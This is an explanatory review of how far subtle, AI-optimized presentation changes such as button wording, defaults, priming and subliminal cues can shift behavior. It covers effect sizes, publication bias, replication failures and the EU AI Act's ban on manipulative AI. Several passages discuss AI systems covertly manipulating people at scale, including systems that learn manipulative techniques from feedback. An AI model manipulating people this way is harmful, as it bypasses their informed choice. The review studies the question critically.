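# How far subtle AI optimization can shift human behavior

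## What counts as a subtle change, and what a ceiling on its effect would mean

Subtle AI optimization is the use of software to choose small features of presentation, such as the wording and position of a button, so that more people do what the software's owner wants. For example, an online shop can label its purchase button "Buy now", "Continue" or "Complete my order", and place it above or below the price. The shop compares versions with an A/B test, a randomized experiment that shows different versions of a product to different users and measures what they do. Twenty wordings, ten colors and five positions make 1,000 versions of the button. A language model can keep writing new wordings, and a learning system can use data about each visitor to choose a version for that person instead of showing everyone the overall winner. The goods, price and delivery terms stay the same throughout,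 and most visitors will never think about the button.

The fear is that whoever owns such a system gains large control over behavior, and that nobody resists because nobody notices. The European Commission makes a careful version of this argument in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It argues that covert techniques get past a person's rational defenses, and that AI systems can make manipulation more effective at scale because they adapt to each person's circumstances and weaknesses. A good salesperson also adapts to each customer, but works with only one at a time.

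Skeptics reply that cues too faint to notice are mostly too faint to matter, and that someone who does not want a kettle will not buy one because the button moved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives them some support. It found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or that it is effective compared with what humans write. It also suggests why such manipulation might be hard. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, people have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life than in an experiment, and rival sources dilute the influence of any one of them. These reasons apply less well to the button, because the shop already has the visitor's attention and no competitor can put a second button on its page.

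### What is subtle and what is not

A subtle change alters how something is shown, ordered, worded or suggested without altering the real options or their terms, and most people either do not notice it or do not connect it with what they do. The green color of a purchase button can therefore be a subtle change even though anyone can see it, because hardly anyone thinks the color had something to do with their purchase.

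The first half of the definition rules out incentives, such as discounts, because they change the terms, and coercion, which removes options or punishes people for taking them. Lies fall outside the definition too, even in small type, such as "Only two left" when the warehouse is full. The second half rules out open persuasion, meaning arguments or appeals whose purpose the person can see, such as an advertisement, a canvasser at the door, or a chatbot that argues for a policy. Such chatbots can move stated opinions by around ten percentage points in experiments, but we can't assume the result applies to button colors, because people who read an argument know that they are reading one.

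A subtle change, by this definition, need not be bad. For example, a clinic might reword its reminder so that more patients turn up. "Manipulation" is narrower and more disputed. Bengio and colleagues define it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and they note that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. "Nudge" overlaps with subtle change. A nudge changes how choices are presented without forbidding any of them or much altering their costs, but some nudges are obvious, such as a large calorie sign over a counter.

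Some practices fall between a subtle change and deception. Suppose a ticket site shows a price of $80 and adds a $20 fee on the last page. An honest site would show the same $100 total at the start, so in one sense only the timing differs. But the buyer acts on a false price for several pages, so any extra sales come at least partly from deception. A large effect from a hidden fee is therefore weak evidence about what harmless-looking changes can do.

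Slanted suggestions are hard to classify for a different reason. A writing assistant can propose phrases that favor one side of a political question, and the writer may accept them without thinking. In one experiment with 1,506 participants, listed by Bengio and colleagues, fewer than 30% detected the bias. The influence can therefore go unnoticed, but the suggestions are partway toward argument because they express opinions, which a button's position does not.

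Whether a ranking change counts as subtle is a matter of degree. Moving a hotel from third place to first is clearly subtle, since every hotel stays on the list. Moving it to page forty also keeps it on the list, but almost nobody will look that far, so the change comes close to removing the option. There is no obvious place to draw the line between these two cases.

### One effect in three units

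Much of the disagreement about small effects comes from the units. Suppose 10% of visitors buy with the old button and 11.4% buy with the new one. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, which is also about the average result of government nudge trials. The relative lift, the change as a share of the starting rate, is 1.4 ÷ 10, or 14%.

Psychologists usually prefer Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). At a 10% starting rate, that is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a rise of 1.4 percentage points gives a d of 0.014 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.047. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, Najmi's essay on experiments at companies such as Google, gives a formula for calculating d directly from lift, by dividing the lift by √((1 − p)/p). At a 10% starting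 rate that root is 3, and 0.14 ÷ 3 is again about 0.047.

By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as a small effect. Najmi's example of a large effect is the height gap between American men and women, which has a d of 1.67. From the same data, a marketing department could report a 14% improvement and a psychologist could report a d of 0.05, a quarter of a small effect, and both would be correct.

| Change in the rate | Percentage points | Relative lift | Cohen's d |
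|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11.4% | 1.4 | 14% | 0.047 |
| 50% to 51.4% | 1.4 | 2.8% | 0.028 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 100% | 0.032 |
| 10% to 16% | 6 | 60% | 0.20 |

The third row shows how a company can report a large lift from a small effect. If one visitor in 1,000 buys an extended warranty and a new wording doubles that, the lift is 100%, but the wording has added only one buyer per 1,000 visitors. In Cohen's d, this doubling is smaller than the 14% lift in the first row. The rarer an action is, the larger its standard deviation is relative to its average, so the same percentage lift produces a smaller d.

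Small effects can still matter to companies. Najmi writes that a mature online service often considers a 1% lift worthwhile because serving more users costs it very little, so nearly all of the extra revenue is profit. Raising the purchase rate by a tenth of a percentage point among 100 million visitors produces 100,000 more purchases. That is significant revenue for the shop, but it is far from control over any particular visitor.

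### Why a measured effect can mislead

Publication bias is the tendency for positive or significant results to be published more often than others. Suppose a new wording truly raises sign-ups by 0.5 percentage points, and a hundred teams test it in experiments with a standard error of 1 point. By luck, about seven teams will measure a rise of roughly 2 points or more, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals publish only those seven results, the published average would be about 2.4 points, almost five times the true effect, even if no one cheated.

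The winner's curse causes a similar problem within a single search. It is the overestimate that results from choosing the version with the best measured result and taking that measurement at face value. If a hundred wordings all work equally well and each is measured with a standard error of 1 point, the best will look about 2.5 points better than the average. With a thousand wordings, the best will look about 3.2 points better. This lead is due entirely to chance and disappears with new visitors. In a real search, some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead usually remains. But when an automated search tries more versions on the same number of visitors, there are more chances of a misleading result as well as more chances of finding a good version. Testing the winner again on new people corrects the overestimate.

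An average effect can hide heterogeneity, meaning real rather than chance differences in effect between interventions, settings or people. Suppose a green button raises purchases by 5 percentage points among half the visitors and lowers them by 5 points among the other half. An ordinary A/B test would find no average effect. A system that can tell the two halves apart could show green only to the first half and raise purchases by 2.5 points overall. This is the best argument for taking personalized optimization seriously even where average effects are close to zero. Some apparent differences between people will be due to chance, though, and the argument holds only if the real ones are large, stable and predictable.

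### Three ceilings

A ceiling is the largest effect a change could have, which is harder to establish than its usual effect. A trial that measures no effect, with an uncertainty of 3 points either way, supports a ceiling of about 3 points, not zero. A ceiling also applies only to a particular setting. A button's wording may determine whether people take a free newsletter, but they may ignore it when they choose a mortgage.

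The average ceiling is the largest average effect that one subtle change could have, given the evidence. The best-case ceiling is the largest effect that a search over many variants could plausibly find. The cumulative ceiling is the largest total effect that many changes together could have on many people over time.

The best case depends on how widely the effects vary, as well as on their average. Suppose the average is 1.4 points and the true effects follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 1,000 variants will be worth about 4.6 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be worth almost 18. A fat tail, a distribution in which rare, very large values are common enough to dominate the total, would allow still more. Researchers must also identify the good variant, which the winner's curse makes difficult. Conversely, one famous success is little help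 in predicting what the next change will do.

The effect of one change does not determine the combined effect of many. Ten changes worth 1.4 points each could add up to 14 points, or to barely more than 1.4 if they all sway the same few undecided people. Effects can also fade as people get used to the changes. But Najmi says several improvements of 2% or 3% in a year can produce substantial growth, and ten lifts of 2% would make 22% if they compounded in full. Even a small total would not set a ceiling on the possible effect, because a platform that changes its layout for one purpose has not searched for the layout that would most affect some other behavior.

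Small average effects cannot refute the fear that subtle AI optimization could shift behavior a lot, because that fear is mostly about the most effective changes and the total effect. The number of variants a machine can try is not enough to justify the fear, either.

### Where European law draws the line

The EU AI Act sets a legal limit on hidden influence. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the wider wording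 followed amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too fast to register, as well as misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, as when a system picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. This is a real possibility for any system that keeps whatever works.

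The thresholds are high, however. Material distortion requires a substantial impact "rather than a minor influence", and advertising does not in itself count as manipulation. The ban would almost certainly not cover the shop's button, but it could cover hidden cues that pushed people into ruinous financial decisions. When judging harm, the Commission considers cumulative effects and the number of people affected, but says the effect on individuals should be material and significant in each case. The ban would therefore probably not cover a one-point shift across a whole population that did trivial harm to each person. The Commission sets no threshold in percentage points. It starts from the "average" individual, a consumer-law standard that involves no statistical test, and allows authorities to look at particular individuals where the manipulation is personalized. Consumer law does not require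 significant harm, so a hidden fee can be illegal there even if the AI Act does not prohibit it.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission adopted its non-binding guidelines two days later. Enforcement started only on 2 August 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles systems that come from the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the Union's own institutions, and national authorities handle the rest. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in 2026 added a ban on "nudification" apps, in effect since December, and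 kept the ban on harmful manipulation, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists first among nine prohibited practices.

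## Laboratory experiments on unnoticed cues

Psychologists have tested hidden influence most directly through priming, exposing someone to a word, image or idea to affect a later, seemingly unrelated response. From the 1990s onward, they reported that a few words about old age made students walk more slowly, and that imagining life as a professor raised people's scores on a trivia quiz. Such effects would be very useful to anyone whose software chooses words and pictures for millions of people, but they almost always disappeared when independent laboratories repeated the experiments.

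### How a word could change an action

Semantic priming is the uncontroversial kind of priming. People who have just read "nurse" recognize the word "doctor" faster than people who have just read "cat". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one partly activates the others, and a person then needs less information to recognize them. This happens even when the first word flashes by too fast to see consciously, so the mind does process some cues that people do not notice. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, includes a synthesis by Van den Bussche and colleagues that put the average effect in studies with words shown this briefly at d = 0.80.

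Social priming theory adds that an active concept also makes the associated behavior more likely. The word "bingo" activates the idea of old age, which activates the idea of slowness, and the person walks more slowly. Psychologists call the step from idea to action the perception-behavior link. The predicted outcome is an action rather than a slightly faster response to a word, and the cue influences it only through a chain of associations. Drawing on neuroscience, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) object in *Behavioral Priming* that even semantic priming seems to need attention to the cue and a fairly strong stimulus. They argue that scattered words about old age provide neither.

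### Old-age words and walking speed

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) reported the best-known example. Students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and some of them were given words associated with old age. As the students left, a researcher in the hallway timed their walk with a stopwatch. Those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, by 1.04 standard deviations in one study and 0.79 in a second. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the height gap between American men and women, measured the same way. Only one of the 19 students questioned seemed aware that the words might have influenced them.

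Each study had only 30 participants, with 15 in each group. At that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it is about d = 0.75 or larger, so any significant effect reported will be large even if the true effect is small.

Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students. They used hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and kept the experimenters from knowing which puzzles each student had received. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average to walk the 9.75-meter stretch, compared with 6.39 seconds for the others. This difference was the opposite of the original result and small enough to be due to chance.

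Doyen and colleagues then tested whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten experimenters and 50 new students, and told half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was an actor who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters also knew which students had seen the words. When experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for students who had seen the old-age words and 6.52 for the rest. When they expected fast walking, the times were almost equal, at 6.07 and 6.01 seconds. The stopwatch readings were more biased. Experimenters who expected fast walking recorded 5.8 seconds for students who had seen the old-age words and 6.43 for the rest.

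Students took 6.75 seconds on average with the experimenters who expected slowness and 6.04 with the others, a larger gap than the words produced in either half. The experimenters' manner may therefore have influenced walking speed more than the words did. This influence would also have gone unnoticed, but it would have come from a person in the room. The evidence is weak because there were only five experimenters on each side.

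Bargh replied that the original experimenters had not known who had seen the old-age words, according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, an August 2026 reanalysis by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack. If so, the experimenters' expectations do not explain the 1996 result, but the replication with 120 people still failed. Bargh also objected that Doyen and colleagues had put an old-age word in every puzzle, so students might have noticed the theme. When the researchers asked them to guess the theme from four pictures, the students chose the old person more often than chance, but 96% of participants saw no link between the puzzles and how they walked.

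Schimmack pooled the 15 tests of old-age priming reported by 2012, from 12 studies, and corrected for publication bias. The average effect was d = 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study should fall, ran from −0.10 to 1.03. The earlier results were therefore consistent with a very large new study finding either no effect or an enormous one. If the true effect were 0.42, a 30-person study would reach significance only about 20% of the time, and two such studies would both do so about 4% of the time.

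The interval is wide because the studies are small and disagree with each other, so it is not evidence that very large effects exist. Schimmack thinks that unpublished failures would probably have lowered the average. Some failures were published, but nobody treated them as failures. For example, in 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues measured effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant, in a paper about the conditions under which priming reverses.

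### Many laboratories, one protocol

Larger samples can settle questions that a hallway experiment with 30 students cannot. In a Registered Replication Report, many laboratories follow one protocol published in advance, and the organizers report every result. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) retested the professor prime this way. In the original 1998 experiment, people in the intelligence condition scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than people in the stupidity condition. In the replication, participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as either a typical professor or a typical soccer hooligan, then answered 30 questions. Ap Dijksterhuis, who co-wrote the original study, helped develop the protocol.

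Among the 4,493 participants in the 23 laboratories that met all the criteria, the professor group scored 0.14 points higher (95% interval −0.71 to 1.00). The interval excludes an effect one-tenth the size of the original. Across all 40 laboratories and 6,454 participants, the difference was −0.02 points.

The result is less clear for participants who saw no link between the writing task and the quiz. They are the relevant group for testing a subtle cue, but about two-thirds of the participants thought that the two tasks might be linked, or that the first had affected the second. Among the remaining third, the professor group scored 2.32 points higher. Across all 40 laboratories, the difference fell to 1.24 points, with an interval that included zero. This comparison is also weaker than a randomized one, because participants were asked about a link after the quiz, and the two groups may have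 answered differently. Even 2.32 points is less than a fifth of the original effect.

McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, tested a claim closer to semantic priming, since they measured a judgment rather than an action. Participants unscrambled 30 sentences that were either mostly hostile ("break his nose") or mostly neutral. They then read about a man who behaved ambiguously, such as by telling a beggar to find a job, and rated his hostility from 0 to 10. In the 1979 experiment, the hostile sentences raised such ratings by about 3 points. In the replication, with 5,610 participants in 22 laboratories, they raised them by 0.08 points, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.16. On a second measure, which used ratings of separate ambiguous acts, the hostile sentences lowered the score by 0.08. McCarthy and colleagues note that the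 original statistics may have contained an error. Small samples and luck may therefore not fully explain the drop from 3 points to 0.08, but the new estimate does not depend on the old one.

### Two syntheses that disagree

Dai and colleagues pooled 351 studies of priming and behavior and found an average effect of d = 0.37, which they consider robust. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) counted only close replications, which follow an earlier experiment's methods as exactly as possible. They found 70 replications of 49 original findings and sorted them by who ran them.

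| Set of studies | Size | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, all | 351 studies | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Dai and colleagues, preregistered only | 13 effects | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues, with an original author | 18 replications | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Mac Giolla and colleagues, independent teams | 52 replications | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

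None of the 52 independent replications found a significant effect in the predicted direction. If priming had no effect, about one replication would still find such a result by chance.

The syntheses disagree mainly because they draw on different kinds of study. Most of Dai and colleagues' data come from journal articles, so publication bias can inflate their average. The original studies in Mac Giolla and colleagues' collection had an average effect of d = 0.72 and a median sample of 57 participants. A study of that size reaches significance only if it finds an effect of about d = 0.53 or larger.

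Dai and colleagues found signs of publication bias. Published effects averaged 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.26. The corrected average depends on what one assumes about the missing studies. It falls to 0.27 if journals strongly favor significant results in either direction, but to 0.03 if they strongly favor only significant results in the predicted direction. Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their data include effects in both directions. The second seems at least as plausible, since a researcher who expects old-age words to slow people down has little reason to write up a study in which the words had no effect. But another method still leaves an effect of about 0.14 under very severe bias, so statistical corrections alone cannot settle the dispute.

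Preregistration offers a more direct check. Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report the one that worked. Only three of the 224 reports in Dai and colleagues' synthesis mentioned preregistration, and the 13 effects in those three averaged d = 0.02. Dai and colleagues answer that 13 effects are too few to be decisive, that most came from replications, and that replicators also make choices that can produce a false negative. The first point is fair, because the interval extends up to 0.24, which would amount to 12 percentage points for a choice that half of people make anyway. Still, the estimate agrees with the much more precise one from the independent teams.

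Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author succeeded, which is harder to explain. Across the whole collection, successful replications had a median of 60 participants, compared with 132 for failed ones, and only one success was preregistered. Selective reporting distorts results most when studies are small and not preregistered, although this does not prove that it occurred here.

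### Does priming depend on context?

Defenders of priming argue that its effects are delicate. A cue that works on American students may not work on Belgian ones, or may fail when people take the test in a group, so a failed replication may only show a limit of the effect. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that, if so, some hidden condition must have cancelled the effect in each of the 52 independent attempts, which involved more than 160 researchers. Unless defenders specify those conditions in advance, no result could count against the theory.

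The spread of the results is a better reason to doubt the defense. If a large effect appeared in some contexts and not in others, laboratories should get very different results. In the independent replications, chance explains virtually all of the variation, and the prediction interval runs only from −0.02 to 0.03. In the main analysis of the hostility project, which used materials in nine languages, results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. The professor project showed some real variation when all 40 laboratories were included, but the average effect was zero.

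A more serious objection is that the independent teams did not choose at random which 35 findings to repeat, and may have picked those they found hardest to believe. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the famous effects than against priming in general. There is also a separate argument that many large priming effects could not coexist without masking one another, which does not depend on which findings the teams chose.

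### Messages too fast to see

The fear of subliminal advertising goes back to James Vicary, who claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola in a cinema by flashing messages on the screen. Researchers failed to reproduce the result, and Vicary eventually confessed that it had been "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*.

Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, pooled experiments on whether subliminal advertising affects choices between products. The average correlation was 0.0585, equivalent to a d of about 0.12, which he describes as very little effect. But if half of customers would have chosen a product anyway, an effect of this size would raise that share by about 6 percentage points, which would matter to most drinks companies. The estimate predates preregistration, so publication bias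 could account for some or all of it.

The most interesting positive results concern people who already want what the message offers. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Karremans and colleagues flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" during a visual task and then asked participants to choose a drink. The flashes made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. Later attempts had mixed results. An experiment with 146 people, all in a condition meant to make them thirsty, found no effect of a flashed brand name, and in another series the effect disappeared when participants made their choice 15 minutes after the flash. *Warning* (2013) reproduced the effect among people for whom the brand was relevant, and found that telling people about the hidden messages weakened it.

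Little evidence suggests that hiding a cue makes it stronger, either. In Dai and colleagues' data, subliminal primes had an average effect of d = 0.41 and visible primes d = 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if that favorable literature is accurate, a company would gain little by flashing a word too fast to see instead of printing it on the page.

### The ceiling on incidental cues

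Incidental cues, meaning words and images unrelated to the decision, have at most a small effect on average. The upper end of the interval for independent replications is d = 0.03, equivalent to a shift of 1.5 percentage points in a choice that half of people make anyway, or 0.9 points in one that 10% make. A shop that placed words about wealth or generosity near its purchase button should expect a smaller effect than that, and quite possibly none.

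Searching through many such cues does not look promising either. Mac Giolla and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of true effects in the independent replications is below 0.01. If that held for incidental cues in general, the best of 1,000 would reach a d of only about 0.03. This best-case figure is much less certain than the average effect, because the spread of true effects is hard to estimate and psychologists thought up these cues by hand.

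Cues tailored to a person or a task could have larger effects. For example, a seller who knows the weather and a customer's recent exercise could show a drink's brand name mostly to thirsty people, seconds before they choose. The replications gave everyone in a group the same kind of cue, so they provide little evidence about such targeting. The low upper limit they suggest also does not apply to changes in the choice itself, such as the order of the options or the default, or to images that software has altered to sway how people judge them.

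## Published nudge studies and the dispute over their average effect

Nudges change the choice itself, for instance by reordering a menu or preselecting an option, so they could work even though incidental cues mostly do not. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled hundreds of nudge experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.43, about 14 times the upper limit for priming in independent replications. Within seven months, the same journal published three critical letters that reanalyzed the data, and two of them put the average close to zero.

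### What the meta-analysis pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The one by Mertens and colleagues included only randomized experiments on individuals that tested a single kind of nudge and measured a real or hypothetical choice. It excluded studies that added sizable financial incentives or education programs. Sample sizes ranged from 14 to 813,990 people. The first published version contained 455 effects from 214 publications, with an average of 0.45. The team later revised 50 of the effects and dropped a few of them because they came from a retracted study, according to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*. That left 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average of 0.43.

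Mertens and colleagues sorted the nudges into three categories. Information nudges describe the options differently or add facts about them, as when a letter compares a household's energy use with that of its neighbors. Structure nudges change how the options are arranged, such as which one is the default or how much effort each takes. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend to do. Structure nudges had the largest average effect, 0.55 in the first version, compared with 0.31 for the weakest category.

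Effect sizes also differed by subject, from about 0.24 for financial choices to 0.65 for food. Mertens and colleagues suggest that people rely less on habits and shortcuts when a decision matters more to them. If so, a nudge that changes what people eat for lunch may have little effect on their pension choices.

The results varied widely around the average. In the first version, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.48 to 1.39, and Mertens and colleagues expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

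### Why 0.43 looked too large

If 10% of people would make a choice anyway, an effect of d = 0.43 raises that share by 13 percentage points, about nine times the average rise in government nudge trials. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) called the figure "implausibly large" in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

The statistician Andrew Gelman had reached the same view within days of publication. Some early critics had focused on 11 papers by Brian Wansink, a food researcher with a record of retractions, but in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, Gelman thought the other 200 or so were the bigger problem. Many of those studies are small, so publication bias can greatly inflate their results. In a study with 14 participants split evenly into two groups, for example, only a difference of about d = 1.2 or more would be statistically significant.

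Gelman's post also quotes the psychologist David Yeager, who compared the average with large and rigorous trials. Monthly letters about neighbors' energy use produce a d of about 0.02 at best, and exercises in which people plan their gym visits or exam preparation produce 0.1 to 0.15. Yeager thinks publication bias is only part of the explanation. A default has to work only once and may reach a d of about 1, while an energy letter has to influence people every evening when they turn out the lights. Studies of single choices will therefore report larger effects than studies of repeated ones, so a literature made up largely of single-choice studies is a poor guide to how much nudges change habits.

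Mertens and colleagues had checked for publication bias themselves. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as you would expect if small studies that found no effect went unpublished. They estimated the average effect at 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They kept the uncorrected figure as their main result because they thought the data only partly supported the assumption of severe bias.

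### How a selection model infers missing studies

A selection model estimates the average effect and the amount of publication bias together. It assumes that true effects follow a distribution, usually a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each study measures its own true effect with random error, whose typical size is the standard error s. Without publication bias, the measured effects should therefore follow a wider bell curve, with variance τ² + s².

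The next ingredient is a publication weight w, the relative chance that a result of a given kind gets into print. A common version has one weight for significant positive results, another for positive results that miss significance, and a third for negative ones. The probability of finding an effect y in the published literature is then proportional to

w(y, s) × N(y; μ, τ² + s²),

where N is the height of the bell curve at y. A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and the weights that make the published results most likely.

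Suppose the best-fitting curve predicts 100 results just above the significance threshold and 100 just below it, but journals contain 100 and 40. The model then gives results below the threshold a weight of 0.4, which implies that 60 studies are missing. Restoring them lowers the average. Nobody has found those 60 studies, however, and a different curve would imply a different number. Removing bias with such models also makes the estimates less precise, as metaresearch.nl's *Low(er) precision of estimators of selection models* explains.

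### Corrected averages near zero

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA). This method averages several selection models and models of how effects shrink as studies get more precise, giving more weight to those that predict the data best. Some publications contributed several results, which RoBMA could not handle properly, so the researchers ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

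| Nudges | Uncorrected d (95% interval) | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 (0.19 to 0.30) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

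Many of the intervals start at exactly zero because some of the averaged models assume no average effect. The letter's title was stronger than its main result, a Bayes factor of 0.95 for nudges as a whole. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and 0.95 is almost exactly even between an average effect and none. The most precise results alone favored an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information nudges (34 to 1), moderate for assistance nudges (9 to 1), and inconclusive for structure nudges.

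Szaszi and colleagues tried three corrections. A selection model gave an average of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.02. Averaging only the studies large enough to reliably detect an effect gave 0.07, and a method that adds mirror images of unmatched results gave 0.08, each with a standard error of 0.03. The last two estimates are small, but chance alone would not easily explain them. If 10% of people already did the behavior, either effect would raise that share by a little over 2 percentage points.

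In the third letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) found that in several subject areas the effects stop abruptly at or just below zero, while a few are very large. Almost 63% of all effects are below the average. Bakdash and Marusich think the cutoff near zero probably exists because researchers did not publish unfavorable results.

In their reply, Mertens and colleagues accepted that publication bias is a problem in this literature, according to erikgahner.dk. That leaves little disagreement over the numbers, because they had already estimated an average effect of 0.08 under severe bias, the same as the highest of Szaszi's three estimates. The two sides still disagree about how severe the bias is and whether the average was worth estimating.

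### Is an average nudge a useful idea?

In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They picked out the smallest and largest effects among reminders. The smallest, d = −0.12, came from Danish canteens that labeled the vegetarian option "dish of the day". Four of 37 students chose that option with the label, compared with 7 of 47 without it. The largest, d = 1.18, came from an American study in which teenagers received texts twice a day about going to bed on time. The average of these two effects would not help someone plan either a menu or a text message.

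The sleep study also shows how bias can enter a meta-analysis. The texts had no significant effect on sleep across all 46 teenagers, but they had a significant effect among the 20 who were white, and the meta-analysis included only that result. Mertens and colleagues had asked for the other students' results but received no answer.

Simmons and colleagues also doubted the corrections for publication bias. For financial nudges, Maier's method gave an average effect of zero and no evidence of any variation. Taken literally, this would mean that making one kind of car insurance the default and reminding borrowers of an honor code both have no effect. They added that publication bias can also lower the average published effect, because researchers may not bother to test a default that everyone expects to have a large effect.

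Maier and his co-authors answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They agreed that ideally nobody would pool such different studies, but said they had to use the original team's collection to check its conclusion. They also defended the average as a guard against flukes. A restaurant with five stars from two reviews is probably not better than one with 4.7 stars from 200, and the sleep study's result of d = 1.18 from 20 teenagers is suspect for the same reason. Their method averages a study's own result with the average for its category, giving the study more weight when it is more precise and when true effects in the category vary more. The sleep study has a standard error of about 0.5, while the estimated standard deviation of true effects in its category is only 0.117. Its own result therefore gets a weight of about 5%, and the estimate falls from 1.18 to 0.07.

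This is reasonable for a noisy subgroup result, but it depends on the category. If a few reminders have large effects and most have none, a bell curve fitted to all of them will lower the estimates for the effective ones too much. The estimate from a large, careful trial would drop less, because the trial's own result would get most of the weight.

In their rejoinder, Maier and his co-authors wrote that they would now call the letter "No Overall Evidence", since they had never shown that all nudges fail. After correction, they estimated the standard deviation of true effects at 0.32 and the share of nudges with an effect above d = 0.3 at 21.5%. They took this as a sign that most nudges are weak. But an effect of d = 0.3 would raise the share of people making a choice from 10% to 19%, and a company that could identify the fifth of nudges that exceed it would find them very valuable.

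### A wide spread around zero

Ulrich Schimmack, who also reanalyzed the old-age priming studies, refitted both kinds of model in *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026). He estimated that true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.5 in the selection model and 0.3 in RoBMA. Both models therefore imply that many nudges have sizable effects and about as many backfire.

A bell curve centered exactly on zero predicts that nudges will backfire as often as they work. This is its weak point, because about 91% of the published effects (roughly 407 of 447) are positive. If journals published every positive result, about 370 negative ones, or nine in ten, would have to be missing.

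Schimmack suggests another possible explanation, which is that nudges seldom backfire, most do very little, and a few do a lot. The published effects would then look much the same, clustered just above zero with a long tail to the right, but few studies would be missing and the true average would be well above zero. The data alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, so the near-zero mean depends on assuming that true effects are symmetric. Schimmack's earlier simulations, described in Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026), showed that models with flexible distributions do better than bell-curve models when the true distribution is not a bell curve.

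A lopsided distribution of effects is plausible for nudges, since people design them to push in a particular direction and usually have some idea of what will work. It is also plausible that researchers abandon nudges that fail. Both are probably true to some degree, which would put the average effect above zero and well below 0.43.

Schimmack also applied a method that uses only positive results and does not assume a bell curve. It estimated their average true effect at d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, and predicted that 72% of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repetition. Social priming studies succeeded less often than that when independent researchers repeated them. Because the method excludes failures, its estimates do not predict what an untested nudge will do. They could also be too high if researchers tried several outcomes or subgroups and reported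 the best, as the sleep study suggests can happen. Szaszi and colleagues add that much of the apparent variation in effects may come from differences in publication bias between studies.

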